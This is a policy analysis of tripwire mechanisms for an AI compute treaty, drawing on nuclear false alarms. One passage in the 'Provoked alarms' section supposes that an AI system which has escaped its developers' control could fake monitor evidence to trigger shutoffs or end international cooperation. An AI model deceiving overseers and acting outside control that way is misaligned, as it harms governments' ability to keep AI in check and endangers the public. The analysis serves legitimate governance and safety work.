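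That argument favours rare, severe punishments, which suits the AI Futures Project's MACD plan better than it suits a partial shutoff. But I am wary of relying on it for a compute treaty, because A is least likely to carry out the harshest threats.

A lax trigger also lets most breakouts through if B isn't deterred. A cartel can survive cheating it never notices, but a country might not survive a rival secretly building superintelligence. Green and Porter mention a gentler option where firms give up some profit in normal times so that price wars can be rarer and shorter. The equivalent for AI might be a looser limit on computing power, so that countries would gain less by breaking it.

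False alarms also make a treaty less worth joining. Gan leaves them out of the model of a 36-month pause but says they could make agreement harder. If we add to Gan's equations a 0.5% monthly rate of false alarms that end the treaty and start a race, the chance of one during the pause is 17%. Keeping the treaty is then worth about 2.25 to B instead of 2.5, and B must face a 43% chance of getting caught to be deterred, up from 32%. The countries would have to pay for more monitoring while gaining less from the treaty. At Gan's original monitoring cost, they would need a response window of just over 12 months. On the first day, B would need only 12 months to catch up, so the treaty would never start.

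### Provoked alarms

The false alarms discussed so far have been accidents, but someone might have a reason to cause one deliberately. A third country could benefit if the two leading AI powers shut down each other's chips. A company that disliked the treaty might hope to discredit it, and a faction in A's own government might want a pretext for cutting off B.

Even a small chance that outsiders could fake a breakout would undo most of the benefit of a second sensor. If they have a 0.1% chance each month of fooling both sensors, the same as the chance of a real breakout, a joint alarm is genuine 47% of the time instead of 97%. Cooling systems fail in quiet months as well as tense ones, but an outsider who wanted A to fire would wait until A already suspected B. A good record in quiet years would therefore be weak evidence that an alarm in a crisis is genuine.

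B might provoke alarms too. After a few harmless ones, each with an innocent explanation, A's leaders could learn to ignore the monitors before a real breakout. The firms in Green and Porter's model prevent this behaviour by refusing to excuse a low price, but if A were equally firm, it would sometimes punish B for an outsider's deception.

AI systems could carry out such a deception on their own initiative, as well as being used by people to do it. A system that had escaped its developers' control might gain if a rival system lost its chips, or if governments stopped cooperating to restrain AI. It might also have access to the records that A's monitors rely on. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They think a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the systems of 2024, but it may be extremely difficult for much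 more capable ones.

A guilty country could also use the possibility of a provoked alarm as an excuse. If A's monitors caught B in a real breakout, B could claim that an outsider had faked the evidence, and A would have to spend part of its response window checking the claim.

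## What do nuclear alert postures and launch on warning teach?

For decades the United States and the Soviet Union had to judge warnings that might be false, with far less time than A's leaders would probably have on the night of the odd electricity readings. Their early-warning systems reported several attacks that weren't happening, and neither country launched a missile in response. Some of what kept those false alarms from leading to a launch would also help in a compute treaty, but a chip shutoff differs from a missile in ways that reverse a few of the nuclear lessons.

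### Launch now, or wait for the explosions?

A missile in a fixed silo is easy to find and, with an accurate enough warhead, easy to destroy. In 1980 a Soviet intercontinental missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast would have taken much less. American leaders who waited for the warheads to land might have lost most of their silo missiles, along with many of the command posts they needed to order a reply. They could have avoided losing the missiles by firing them on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead landed. This is called launching on warning, and if the sensors were wrong, it would have started a nuclear war.

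Detecting the launch, checking it, finding the president and sending out the order would have taken most of the 30 minutes. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, quotes former CIA director Robert Gates as writing that the president would have had three to seven minutes to decide.

The alternative was to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survived. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that this was much harder than most people assumed. A retaliatory force had to be affordable in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its targets. A force that failed at any one of these six steps was useless. If each side could destroy the other's forces by striking first, Wohlstetter wrote, they would be like gunfighters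 in a Western, and holding fire would be extremely risky for either. If each could retaliate even after being struck first, both could wait and take more care over accidents.

Schelling made the same point with numbers in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Two hundred bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of surviving one. The smaller force also keeps leaders calmer, because they can wait to see whether a warning is true, while the owner of the 2,000 has to get them into the air at the first sign of trouble or expect to lose 1,800. The superpowers achieved something like this with submarines that were very hard to find at sea, which meant a president who doubted the sensors could wait and still retaliate.

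Survivable forces don't remove every reason to hurry. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, points out that if war seems likely enough, a first strike may look like the least bad option even to a state sure to suffer terrible retaliation. But Powell also finds games that stay completely stable even when striking first brings an advantage, so the drafters of a compute treaty may not need to eliminate every such advantage.

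### How one side's vigilance alarms the other

Schelling tried to work out mathematically how the fears of the householder and the burglar build on each other, and found that they don't if both people are calm and calculating. If each knows how likely the other is to shoot for no good reason, either that chance is already high enough to justify shooting first or it isn't, and worrying about the other's fears doesn't change that.

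Each side's fear of the other builds up if both rely on imperfect warning systems. Each has to decide how much evidence of an attack it needs before it acts. If side A requires very little, it may mistake a seagull for a bomber. When A becomes more worried about side B, it lowers its standard of evidence and becomes more likely to attack by mistake. That gives B a good reason to lower its own standard, which makes A more worried still, even though neither side wants a war.

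Both sides would be safer if both demanded more evidence before acting. Schelling's model includes a case where two sides prefer peace to a successful surprise attack and are equally likely to attack deliberately. If they could choose only between identical warning systems and none, they would do best to agree on none. But a promise to demand more evidence is hard to enforce, because the standard depends partly on how long leaders will wait to be sure, which no inspector can observe. A compute treaty would have the same problem, since B could inspect the machines that sign its licences but couldn't observe how much doubt A's cabinet would tolerate.

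Schelling thought the richer side might sensibly pay to improve its rival's warning system. By the same reasoning, A should want B to have excellent monitors, because B's false alarms could stop A's chips.

### Seven conferences a day

In 1980, after two false alarms within a week, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they counted the conference calls officers had held to discuss what the sensors had picked up. The calls linked the Pentagon and other command posts with NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watched for attacks.

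| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment, with senior commanders | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 | 0 |

That is about seven conferences a day. Nearly all concerned changes to the sensors or harmless events, such as natural phenomena that resembled a rocket's heat. Something looked like a possible threat about twice a week, and only four cases in 18 months led to a threat assessment. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, lists a fifth, on 6 June 1980, but the Defense Department's account mentions only a lower-level conference that day.

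Two of the four alarms began with real objects. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one at first seemed headed for the United States. On 3 October 1979 a radar picked up a falling piece of an old rocket and reported a missile launch off Oregon. William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he told his boss that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

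Frequent alarms gave the crews practice, but they also made some people too relaxed. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Under a compute treaty, the problem might instead be inexperience. If there were only one serious alarm every few years, the people on duty would probably never have handled one.

### Four false alarms

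Four alarms have become the standard cases, two American and two on the Soviet or Russian side.

| Date | Cause | Duration | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data in NORAD's live computers | About six minutes | Satellites and radars detected no attack |
| 3 June 1980 | A failed chip in a NORAD communications computer | 33 minutes | Sensors detected nothing, and displays disagreed |
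| 26 September 1983 | Sunlight reflecting off clouds towards a Soviet satellite | Minutes | The duty officer judged it false |
| 25 January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket | Minutes | The rocket flew away from Russia |

In November 1979, a false warning of attack led NORAD to send up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers then checked the raw satellite data and called the radar stations, and neither source showed an attack. They dismissed the warning after about six minutes, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the head of the Air Force that nobody had been able to reproduce the failure in four months of tests. He left open whether a person or a computer had caused it, though the usual explanation is that a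 technician loaded a training tape by mistake.

They may have been quick to doubt the alarm because nothing else was wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of their scepticism to low tension between the superpowers. A's analysts wouldn't have that reason for doubt during a treaty breakdown.

The alarm of June 1980 lasted longer. At 2:26 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, indicated that submarines had launched two missiles at the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, the count then jumped to 200. In less than two minutes SAC had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first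 warning, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and soon it showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already.

NORAD's own screens were clear throughout. A 46-cent chip had begun randomly inserting the digit 2 into messages that should have contained only zeros. Hart and Goldwater report that officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

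Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was about a minute from waking the president during one of these alarms when his aide called to say that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. A call at three in the morning fits the June date better.

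The Soviet alarm of September 1983 came at a much worse time. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. A new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't trust the new satellites, and the ground radars had not confirmed anything. He later admitted he hadn't been sure. Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted a warning of five missiles. But of the four cases, this one most resembles a treaty breakdown, and its outcome depended heavily on one man's judgement.

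In January 1995 a rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights rose off the coast of Norway, and Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Officers activated the briefcase that President Yeltsin would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. Analysts disagree about how serious the danger was, since relations were good and a single missile would have been a strange way to begin a war. The undelivered notice is the more useful lesson for a compute treaty. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 could fail in the same way if a message from B about a broken cooling system reached A's foreign ministry but not the analysts watching B's chips.

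People still disagree about how close these alarms came to causing disaster. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980. GAO (1985) told Congress that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". A commentary on the defence website Warrior Maven calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated, noting that no missile attack conference had ever taken place. The events fit the milder view better, at least for 1980, because several more people would have had to make mistakes before anyone launched. But four alarms without a launch prove very little, since that record is statistically compatible with a chance of disaster as high as one in two per alarm. How people stopped the alarms is better evidence, and in three of the four cases they could check the sensor raising the alarm against a second kind of sensor.

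### When the safeguard is the fault

Brown told Carter to expect more false alarms but assured him that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, was less confident. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) treated such failures as normal in complicated systems and criticised officials for blaming a cheap chip or a careless technician instead of the system's design. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argued that the same false alarm could have gone much worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

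The events of June 1980 support Sagan, because the safeguards caused much of the trouble. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the chip failed, the test messages became false attack warnings.

After the 3 June alarm, engineers installed a program to catch the error if it recurred. NORAD then tried to reproduce the fault by running its equipment in the same configuration. The fault recurred on 6 June, the new program failed to catch the error, and SAC's bomber crews started their engines again. Even ending the first alarm had caused an escalation. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Calling the conference automatically triggered other preparations,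 so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was happening.

Some of this was avoidable. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979, and its superiors had refused for lack of funds. Afterwards the government spent $16 million on one. But Sagan argues that adding safeguards also adds new connections, and that people can't foresee all the ways these might fail together. Test data in a live system had also fooled NORAD 17 years earlier, during the Cuban missile crisis. On 28 October 1962, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. Operators had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.

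In 1980, NORAD's remedy was to make its line checks look nothing like attack warnings. This remedy wouldn't work for a tripwire that runs on continue messages, because the same routine message both shows that the line is working and keeps B's chips running.

The senators also asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of nonsense data. In June 1980 the officers were good at spotting errors, but Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" afterward. A state planning to break out of the treaty could start while A's engineers were still looking for the cause of the last false alarm.

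### Would it help to take the missiles off alert?

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, thought readiness to launch quickly was itself the problem. By his account, American planners built launching under attack into their war plans in the late 1970s, which weakened older safeguards such as waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress. A false warning is much more dangerous if missiles can be launched within minutes.

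In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took 450 Minuteman missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev soon did the same with about 500 Soviet ones. Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel proposed going much further in *Scientific American* in 1997. Technicians could, for example, pin open a safety switch in each American silo, so that someone would have to visit the missile before anyone could launch it. They could also store some warheads away from their missiles. A president would then have hours or days to discover that a warning was false, because no missiles would be ready to launch sooner.

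Opponents replied that this would only move the danger. In a serious crisis each side would want its missiles back on alert, and each would watch for signs that the other had started. Suppose sides A and B both need 24 hours to restore their missiles to alert, and A begins ten hours before B notices. A's missiles will then be ready ten hours before B's. Knowing this, B might start at the first rumour. The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy rejected lower alert rates partly because they could tempt an adversary to attack before the United States had finished restoring its forces.

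The reply applies most strongly to a state whose other weapons are easy to destroy. If B has submarines hidden at sea, A's ten-hour lead gives it little advantage, because B can still retaliate. Russia kept few submarines at sea in the 1990s, so it would have had more to fear from such a race than the United States. Survivable forces are again the more basic remedy, because a state that has them can take its other missiles off alert and still be able to retaliate.

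Neither government has accepted Blair's case in full. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI estimated that about 2,100 warheads were on high alert on ballistic missiles in January 2025, nearly all of them American or Russian. The 2022 American nuclear review affirmed that the United States could launch under attack but did not rely on doing so. Under Russia's doctrine, as revised in November 2024, reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia is one possible ground for using nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting both countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. China long stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, but the Pentagon has reported for several years that China is building the satellites and radars it would need to launch on warning. China, the state most likely to sign a compute treaty with the United States,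 may therefore be moving towards quicker nuclear responses.

For chips, taking missiles off alert would correspond to using longer licences. If A signs licences for a month at a time, it can't stop all of B's chips tonight, even if it panics. The objection about a race is weaker here, because A's restraint would be much harder to undo. A can't shorten a licence that B already holds, whereas a missile crew can remove a safety pin in a crisis. A can only issue shorter licences as the old ones expire, which would take a month with staggered dates, and B could watch it happen. But B would also know how long it had before A controlled its chips day by day, and might use that month for a breakout.

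### The Soviet system that could retaliate without its leaders

The Soviet leaders worried more about being killed in a first strike than about losing their silos. If an American strike on Moscow killed everyone who could order a launch, even well-protected missiles might never be fired. This was another of Wohlstetter's hurdles, and it gave Soviet leaders a reason to launch early, before they could be killed.

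By the 1980s, the Soviet military had developed a system called Perimeter to deal with this. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the leadership, authority would pass to a few officers deep in a bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit orders to the missiles in their silos.

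Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command systems, later argued that Perimeter made an early launch less likely. A leader facing an ambiguous warning could turn the system on and wait. If the warning was false, nothing would happen, and if it was true, the Soviet Union would still retaliate. Blair was uneasy about leaving the decision to so few people with so much automation. Both may well be right, since Perimeter could have reduced the risk of a leader launching hastily while adding the risk that worried Blair. No leader is known to have relied on it during a real alarm, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from interviews with former officers. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it still existed.

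Yarynich's argument works even if the enemy has never heard of Perimeter, because the system's purpose is to calm the side that owns it. A secret Perimeter could stop a Soviet leader from panicking, but it couldn't discourage an American planner from aiming at Moscow, because a deterrent only works if the other side knows about it.

A shutoff based on continue messages has part of this effect built in. Destroying the centre where A signs B's licences would stop B's own chips, so A's leaders don't have to act quickly for fear of losing the centre. But Perimeter could trigger a launch only if someone had turned it on, its sensors had detected nuclear explosions, communications had failed and officers agreed. The chip shutoff requires only that the messages stop, which an expired certificate can also cause.

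### What changes when the weapon is a licence?

| | Launching a missile on warning | Refusing to license chips |
|---|---|---|
| Can leaders undo it? | No | Yes, unless the chips have been destroyed |
| Deaths | Possibly millions | None directly, though lost services could kill |
| Time to decide | Minutes | Probably days, but less as compute grows |
| Effect on the feared attack | None, as the warheads still arrive | Stops or slows the breakout |
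| Equipment that has to work | The attacker's own missiles | Chips inside the victim's buildings |

Leaders act sooner when they can reverse the action, although a mistake they can correct is also better than one they can't. Wohlstetter explained that a government could send bombers towards their targets on fairly weak evidence because it could recall them, whereas it would need clearer evidence to launch a missile and was less likely to do so at all. Events in June 1980 support this. SAC twice started its bombers' engines on false data, the first time within two minutes, but nobody came close to launching a missile.

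A chip shutoff falls between the two. A can reverse it, as with the bombers, but it harms B immediately, whereas bombers running their engines on an American runway harm no one. Reversibility would therefore make each mistake less harmful but probably make mistakes more common. B might also respond before A had reversed the shutoff. Moscow complained about the false alarm of November 1979 even though it had suffered no harm. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and American officials sent a reply that Shulman found gratuitously insulting. B would expect a better reply if its data centres had just been shut down.

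The extra time helps less than it seems to, because checking a warning could use up most of the time available. Ten days is about 2,000 times as long as a president's seven minutes, and it would let A's leaders telephone B, sleep and consult people who disagree with them. But in 1980 officers could check a warning against the satellites and radars within a few minutes of a 30-minute flight, while under the draft treaty's timetable A might wait until day 12 of a two-week sprint for the inspectors' answer. The officers had a larger share of their time left after checking. A's response window could also shrink every year, whereas the flight time of an intercontinental missile has hardly changed since the 1960s.

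Nuclear strategists could tell leaders to wait because launching early achieves little. A missile fired on warning doesn't stop the warheads already in flight, and a country with submarines at sea can retaliate just as well later. A shutoff, by contrast, removes the capability in dispute, but only if A uses it before B's breakout is complete. The nuclear advice to ride out an attack is therefore a poor guide for A. Waiting would make sense only if A could defend itself against whatever B built, or if B's chips were restricted so tightly that B could do little in the meantime.

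Wohlstetter also described a safeguard that a tripwire reverses. American bombers that took off on a warning flew to a set point and turned back unless they received an order to continue, so a bomber with a broken radio would return home. The alternative was to let them fly on unless someone recalled them. If 500 bombers took off under that rule and each had a 0.1% chance of missing the recall, there would be a 39% chance after a single false alarm that at least one would fly on and start a war. After five false alarms, the chance would be 92%.

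When chips need continue messages to keep running, a loss of contact shuts them off instead of cancelling the threat, so B can't prevent a shutoff by blocking the messages. The harm from a failure depends on where it happens. If one chip in a thousand misses its message, B loses 0.1% of its computing power, which is far less harm than a stray bomber could do. If A's signing system fails, B loses all of its computing power, whereas a failure at SAC's headquarters would have brought every bomber home.

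A missile's owner can test, guard and replace it. A's shutoff for B's chips depends on hardware in B's buildings, where B's engineers can work on it every day, so A may not know whether it still works until A needs it. If A's spies report that B is close to a workaround, A must choose, like a commander with missiles in exposed silos, whether to use the shutoff now or risk losing it. Extra data centres wouldn't remove that pressure. A's leaders could wait calmly only if they believed that the shutoff would still work the next day, or that they could manage without it.

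A crisis over the AI treaty could also make a nuclear crisis more dangerous. Hermann, writing in the 1980s, noted that experts generally thought stability would improve if both superpowers trusted their command systems, as well as their weapons, to survive an attack. If either country used treaty-bound chips to analyse satellite images or radar data, the other could disable part of its nuclear warning system by letting the chips' licences lapse. Officers would then have to judge a possible missile attack with fewer sensors than NORAD had in 1980, just after a hostile act by the rival. Exempting those chips would avoid this but leave each side some computing power outside the treaty's control.

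## Which design choices would make a tripwire safer?

Exempting the chips used for missile warning removes one danger but leaves each side with some computing power that its rival can't shut off. Most ways of making a tripwire safer involve a similar trade-off. Nobody has tried any of them in a treaty, so the ratings below are judgements based on design papers, models and nuclear history.

| Fix | Deters a breakout? | Less gain from acting first? | Fewer or milder mistakes? | Fast enough? | Main cost |
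|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing chips before stopping them | Almost as well | Little change | Much milder | For a sprint of weeks | Extra progress for a sprinter |
| Baseline ruleset | Blocks the sprint but punishes less | Yes | Much milder | Yes | Hard to build and to patch |
| Grace period at full speed | No | A little | Fewer | Often not | More time for a sprinter |
| Grace period at reduced speed | Yes | A little | Fewer | Usually | An innocent B pays for the inquiry |
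| Majority approval for extensions | Less well | Little change | Fewer | Only if a third bloc agrees | Two blocs can coerce a third |
| Reserve compute | Less well | Only if it mainly helps the side that waits | Milder | Leaves a slow sprint possible | Weaker penalty |
| Fast restoration | Less well | A little | Milder | No effect | Milder threat |
| Joint centre and hotline | Little change | Yes | Fewer | Saves time | Reveals secrets and suspicions |
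| Data centres in third countries | Yes, if B believes the threat | No, it adds to the gain | Mistakes become permanent | Yes | Seizure, and reliance on the hosts |
| Less growth in compute | Yes | Yes | Fewer | Yes, with far more time | May require riskier kinds of AI |

### Slowing the chips first

Suppose a chip that misses its continue message runs at half speed for a day and at a tenth of its speed the next day, then stops. If A's signing centre crashes and recovers within a day, B loses half a day's work instead of a whole one. Complete stoppages also become much rarer. When two blocs must both sign and each misses 1% of its daily messages, an abrupt shutoff would stop the chips about every seven weeks. With two days of slowing, they would stop only if messages failed three days in a row, which would happen about once in 340 years if failures on different days were unrelated. A lost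 key or a serious software fault could last for days, so stoppages would be more frequent than that, but the improvement should still be large.

The slowdown gives a cheating B some extra progress. Under the rule that ten times the compute makes research five times as fast, research runs at about 62% of normal speed on half the compute and 20% on a tenth. B therefore gains about 0.8 days of normal progress over the two days, which A can tolerate if the sprint takes two weeks. If the sprint takes 14 hours, B finishes in under 23 hours on half the compute, before the second stage begins.

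### Keeping hospitals and banks running

Petrie and colleagues define a baseline ruleset as a simple and fairly restrictive set of rules that a chip can fall back on when its licence or full ruleset expires. Aarne and Petrie suggest it could contain two kinds of permission. Small clusters with slow network connections could run anything, since malicious actors will probably be able to get that much computing power anyway. Larger clusters could run any workload that the authorities had previously approved, such as a model they had confirmed to be safe. After A refused to sign, a hospital could still use an approved model to read scans, and a bank could still check for fraud.

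A baseline would make A's threat more believable, because A would lose less when B retaliated. If a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and a baseline cut A's loss from 20 to 5, a 5% chance of catastrophe would be enough to justify firing, down from 20%. But B would also lose less, so deterring it would require a higher chance of A firing. If B expects to gain 5 from an unanswered breakout, a 20% chance is enough to deter it when it would lose 20 if A fires, but the chance has to be 50% when it would lose only 5.

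That calculation understates the deterrent, because B also needs the breakout to succeed. If the baseline doesn't allow a sprint, B can't get what it wanted, even though its hospitals keep running. A baseline therefore removes much of the punishment for a breakout but still mostly prevents one from succeeding. A treaty could add a penalty later, once inspectors had established that B had cheated.

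It is hard to write rules that let a hospital keep using AI but block a sprint to build more advanced systems. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be technically very challenging in early versions of the hardware. They also point out that AI systems already seem to speed up research on algorithms, so a state with plenty of computing power could use its models to develop better algorithms. An approved model that helps doctors might also help B's AI researchers. The baseline would have to limit how many copies of the model B could run or what they could work on, and the second is much harder for a chip to check.

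A fallback version that nobody can revoke is also hard to repair. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that nobody could patch a security flaw in it without the users' cooperation. If the treaty collapsed, B would be the user and would have no reason to cooperate. An irrevocable fallback that only slows the chips would be simpler to write and might contain fewer flaws, but it would slow chips in hospitals as well as laboratories.

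Aarne and Petrie also consider treating chips for AI research separately from chips that serve customers. Each bloc could have a veto over the research chips, while the customer-serving chips ran on the baseline. This seems the most promising version, because A's refusal would then mainly affect the chips it was worried about. Major states would still resist being shut out of advanced research indefinitely, so they would have a reason to settle the dispute.

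### Inspecting a sprinter without giving it time

If B gets five days to explain odd readings while its chips run at full speed, it can complete five days of a two-week sprint. If A first slows the chips to a tenth of their speed, B can complete only half a day's worth of the sprint in that time.

With B's chips slowed, A could wait for the results of a thorough inquiry. Under the timetable in the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, A might not have the inspectors' answer until day 12. Suppose A's monitors notice the problem on day 3 and the chips slow down half a day later, on average. By day 12, B would have completed the equivalent of only 5.2 days of its sprint. But an innocent B would lose 90% of its computing power for eight and a half days if the slowdown covered the whole country.

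A might also invent suspicions to slow B down. The treaty could discourage this by requiring A to slow its own chips by the same share during an inspection, but that would also make A slower to report genuine suspicions.

Inspectors would finish sooner if they were already on site. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the AI Futures Project's plan, describes licensed data centres where each country's auditors can inspect the other's equipment. Outside connections would be so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. These precautions would help close one of the worst gaps in a shutoff, since a cheater that can't copy its models out can't resume the race with them elsewhere. But they are meant mainly to contain the AI, and would work less well if B's government controlled the guards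 and wanted to get the models out.

### What a hotline can settle

Washington and Moscow opened their first hotline in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, when some messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. If A's signing centre crashed, a hotline would let A tell B at once. But the call alone shouldn't change B's mind much, because A would claim a crash whether or not there had been one.

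Engineers from B working inside A's signing centre could give B better evidence about whether a stoppage was deliberate. In a tense month, B may believe there is a 92% chance that it was. Suppose the engineers would confirm 95% of genuine faults, but a faked fault would fool them in 10% of deliberate cut-offs. If they reported a fault, B's estimate would drop to 54%. If A could fool them only 1% of the time, it would drop to about 10%.

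American and Russian officers set a precedent for sharing a room when they watched missile-warning data together in Colorado over New Year 2000, in case the millennium bug caused a false alarm. That June, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened, partly because the two governments couldn't settle who would pay taxes and accept liability. A joint centre for chips would raise more sensitive questions, since each side would learn how the other signs licences and what makes it suspicious. If B were cheating, it would also learn early that A had noticed something. That seems acceptable, because B would get the same warning from A's first question.

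### Votes, reserves and restarts

Letting any two of three blocs extend existing permissions would keep a crash in one country from stopping everyone's chips, but two blocs could then protect a cheater or coerce the third. Separate rules for each kind of chip would limit both problems. Chips that serve customers could keep running with two signatures, and a bloc would still have the baseline if the other two joined against it. Research chips would need all three signatures.

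To stop a bloc from secretly keeping its own chips on old rules, Aarne and Petrie suggest holding each bloc's signing key inside a secure processor that numbers every signature and refuses to sign two conflicting permissions. They leave the details to further research. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains that this is hard because proving that nobody signed something would probably take hardware evidence from every device that holds the key. The backup keys that protect against accidents therefore give inspectors more devices to check.

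Reserve compute makes a cut-off less frightening, but it can also embolden a state that wants to strike first. A larger reserve would allow a faster sprint. A two-week sprint would take about a year with 1% of B's fleet in reserve and 16 weeks with 5%. Some supporters of Plan A would stock part of the reserve with chips that have a safe model built into their circuits and can run nothing else. These chips could keep services going without helping a sprint, though they would become outdated as models improved.

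Restoring chips quickly reduces the harm from a mistake. A could prepare the restart licences before it refused to sign, so that they were ready as soon as inspectors cleared B. But B would try to steal them, and A would be more willing to cut B off if it expected to undo the harm within hours. After a real violation, restoration should be slower. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the violator could accept more intrusive inspections for a time, because rivals that discovered one secret data centre would wonder whether it had others.

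### Where the chips stand

The sites in Mongolia and Canada that Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours do well on deterrence and speed, if the rival would actually destroy them. If the sites were further from the rival, the two countries might fight over them or not bother to destroy them. The arrangement does badly on the other two tests, because troops can seize a data centre before the rival destroys it and nobody can restore a wrecked chip.

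Mutual destruction also creates a reason to trigger it that has nothing to do with breakout. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan argues that if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, China might trigger the destruction deliberately and come out ahead. An erratic president might also trigger it for no good reason.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, would instead gather the chips within each country. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-H100 threshold and move it into a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this would affect few private owners. Governments would then update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give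 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors should be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

Concentrating chips at a few large, known sites makes them easier to watch and, if necessary, disable, but also easier to bomb. As with missiles in fixed silos, a state that feared an attack might want to act before it lost them. A working remote shutoff would remove some of that danger, because a rival wouldn't need to bomb chips it could stop by withholding the signature they require.

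MIRI's draft also contains a gentler veto. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any training run that is below the outright limit but above 10^22 operations. If the Chinese inspector refuses to approve a run out of spite, an American company has to wait, but the chips that serve hospitals keep working. An error would therefore do much less harm than under a daily shutoff. However, the inspectors can veto only the runs they know about, so A would still need some way to stop a secret one.

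### Should the treaty let compute grow?

A slower sprint would make almost every other fix safer. A could use longer grace periods, tolerate more missed messages and wait for inspectors, because losing a few days would matter less. This is a strong argument for limiting the number of chips, and Forethought uses it to criticize Plan A, which lets compute grow while holding back better algorithms.

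Plan A's supporters want the chips for safer but less efficient methods, such as large models that write out their reasoning in words people can read. Companies short of chips would be more tempted to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't understand. Forethought accepts that growth through hardware is probably safer in this respect, but argues that researchers will eventually have to learn to align neuralese systems.

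Supporters also think the treaty can't last forever, so the world should make good use of it while it does. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear treaties that lasted a few decades and the Iran deal, which the United States left after about two years. Under Plan A, both countries would raise the permitted level of AI at the same rate and then pause in the mid-2030s, when their systems were about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems would spend the following years working on how to make superintelligence safe.

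But the timing is bad for a tripwire. One supporter of Plan A estimates a 50% chance that the deal collapses or seriously deteriorates within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, there is a 19% chance of this in the first three years and a 31% chance in the next seven. Most of the danger would therefore come after 2033, when Forethought expects a sprint to take two weeks or less.

Forethought argues that starting with software keeps more options open, because governments can build more data centres later but would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. The argument is persuasive about chips, but better software developed in the meantime would also speed up a race if the treaty failed.

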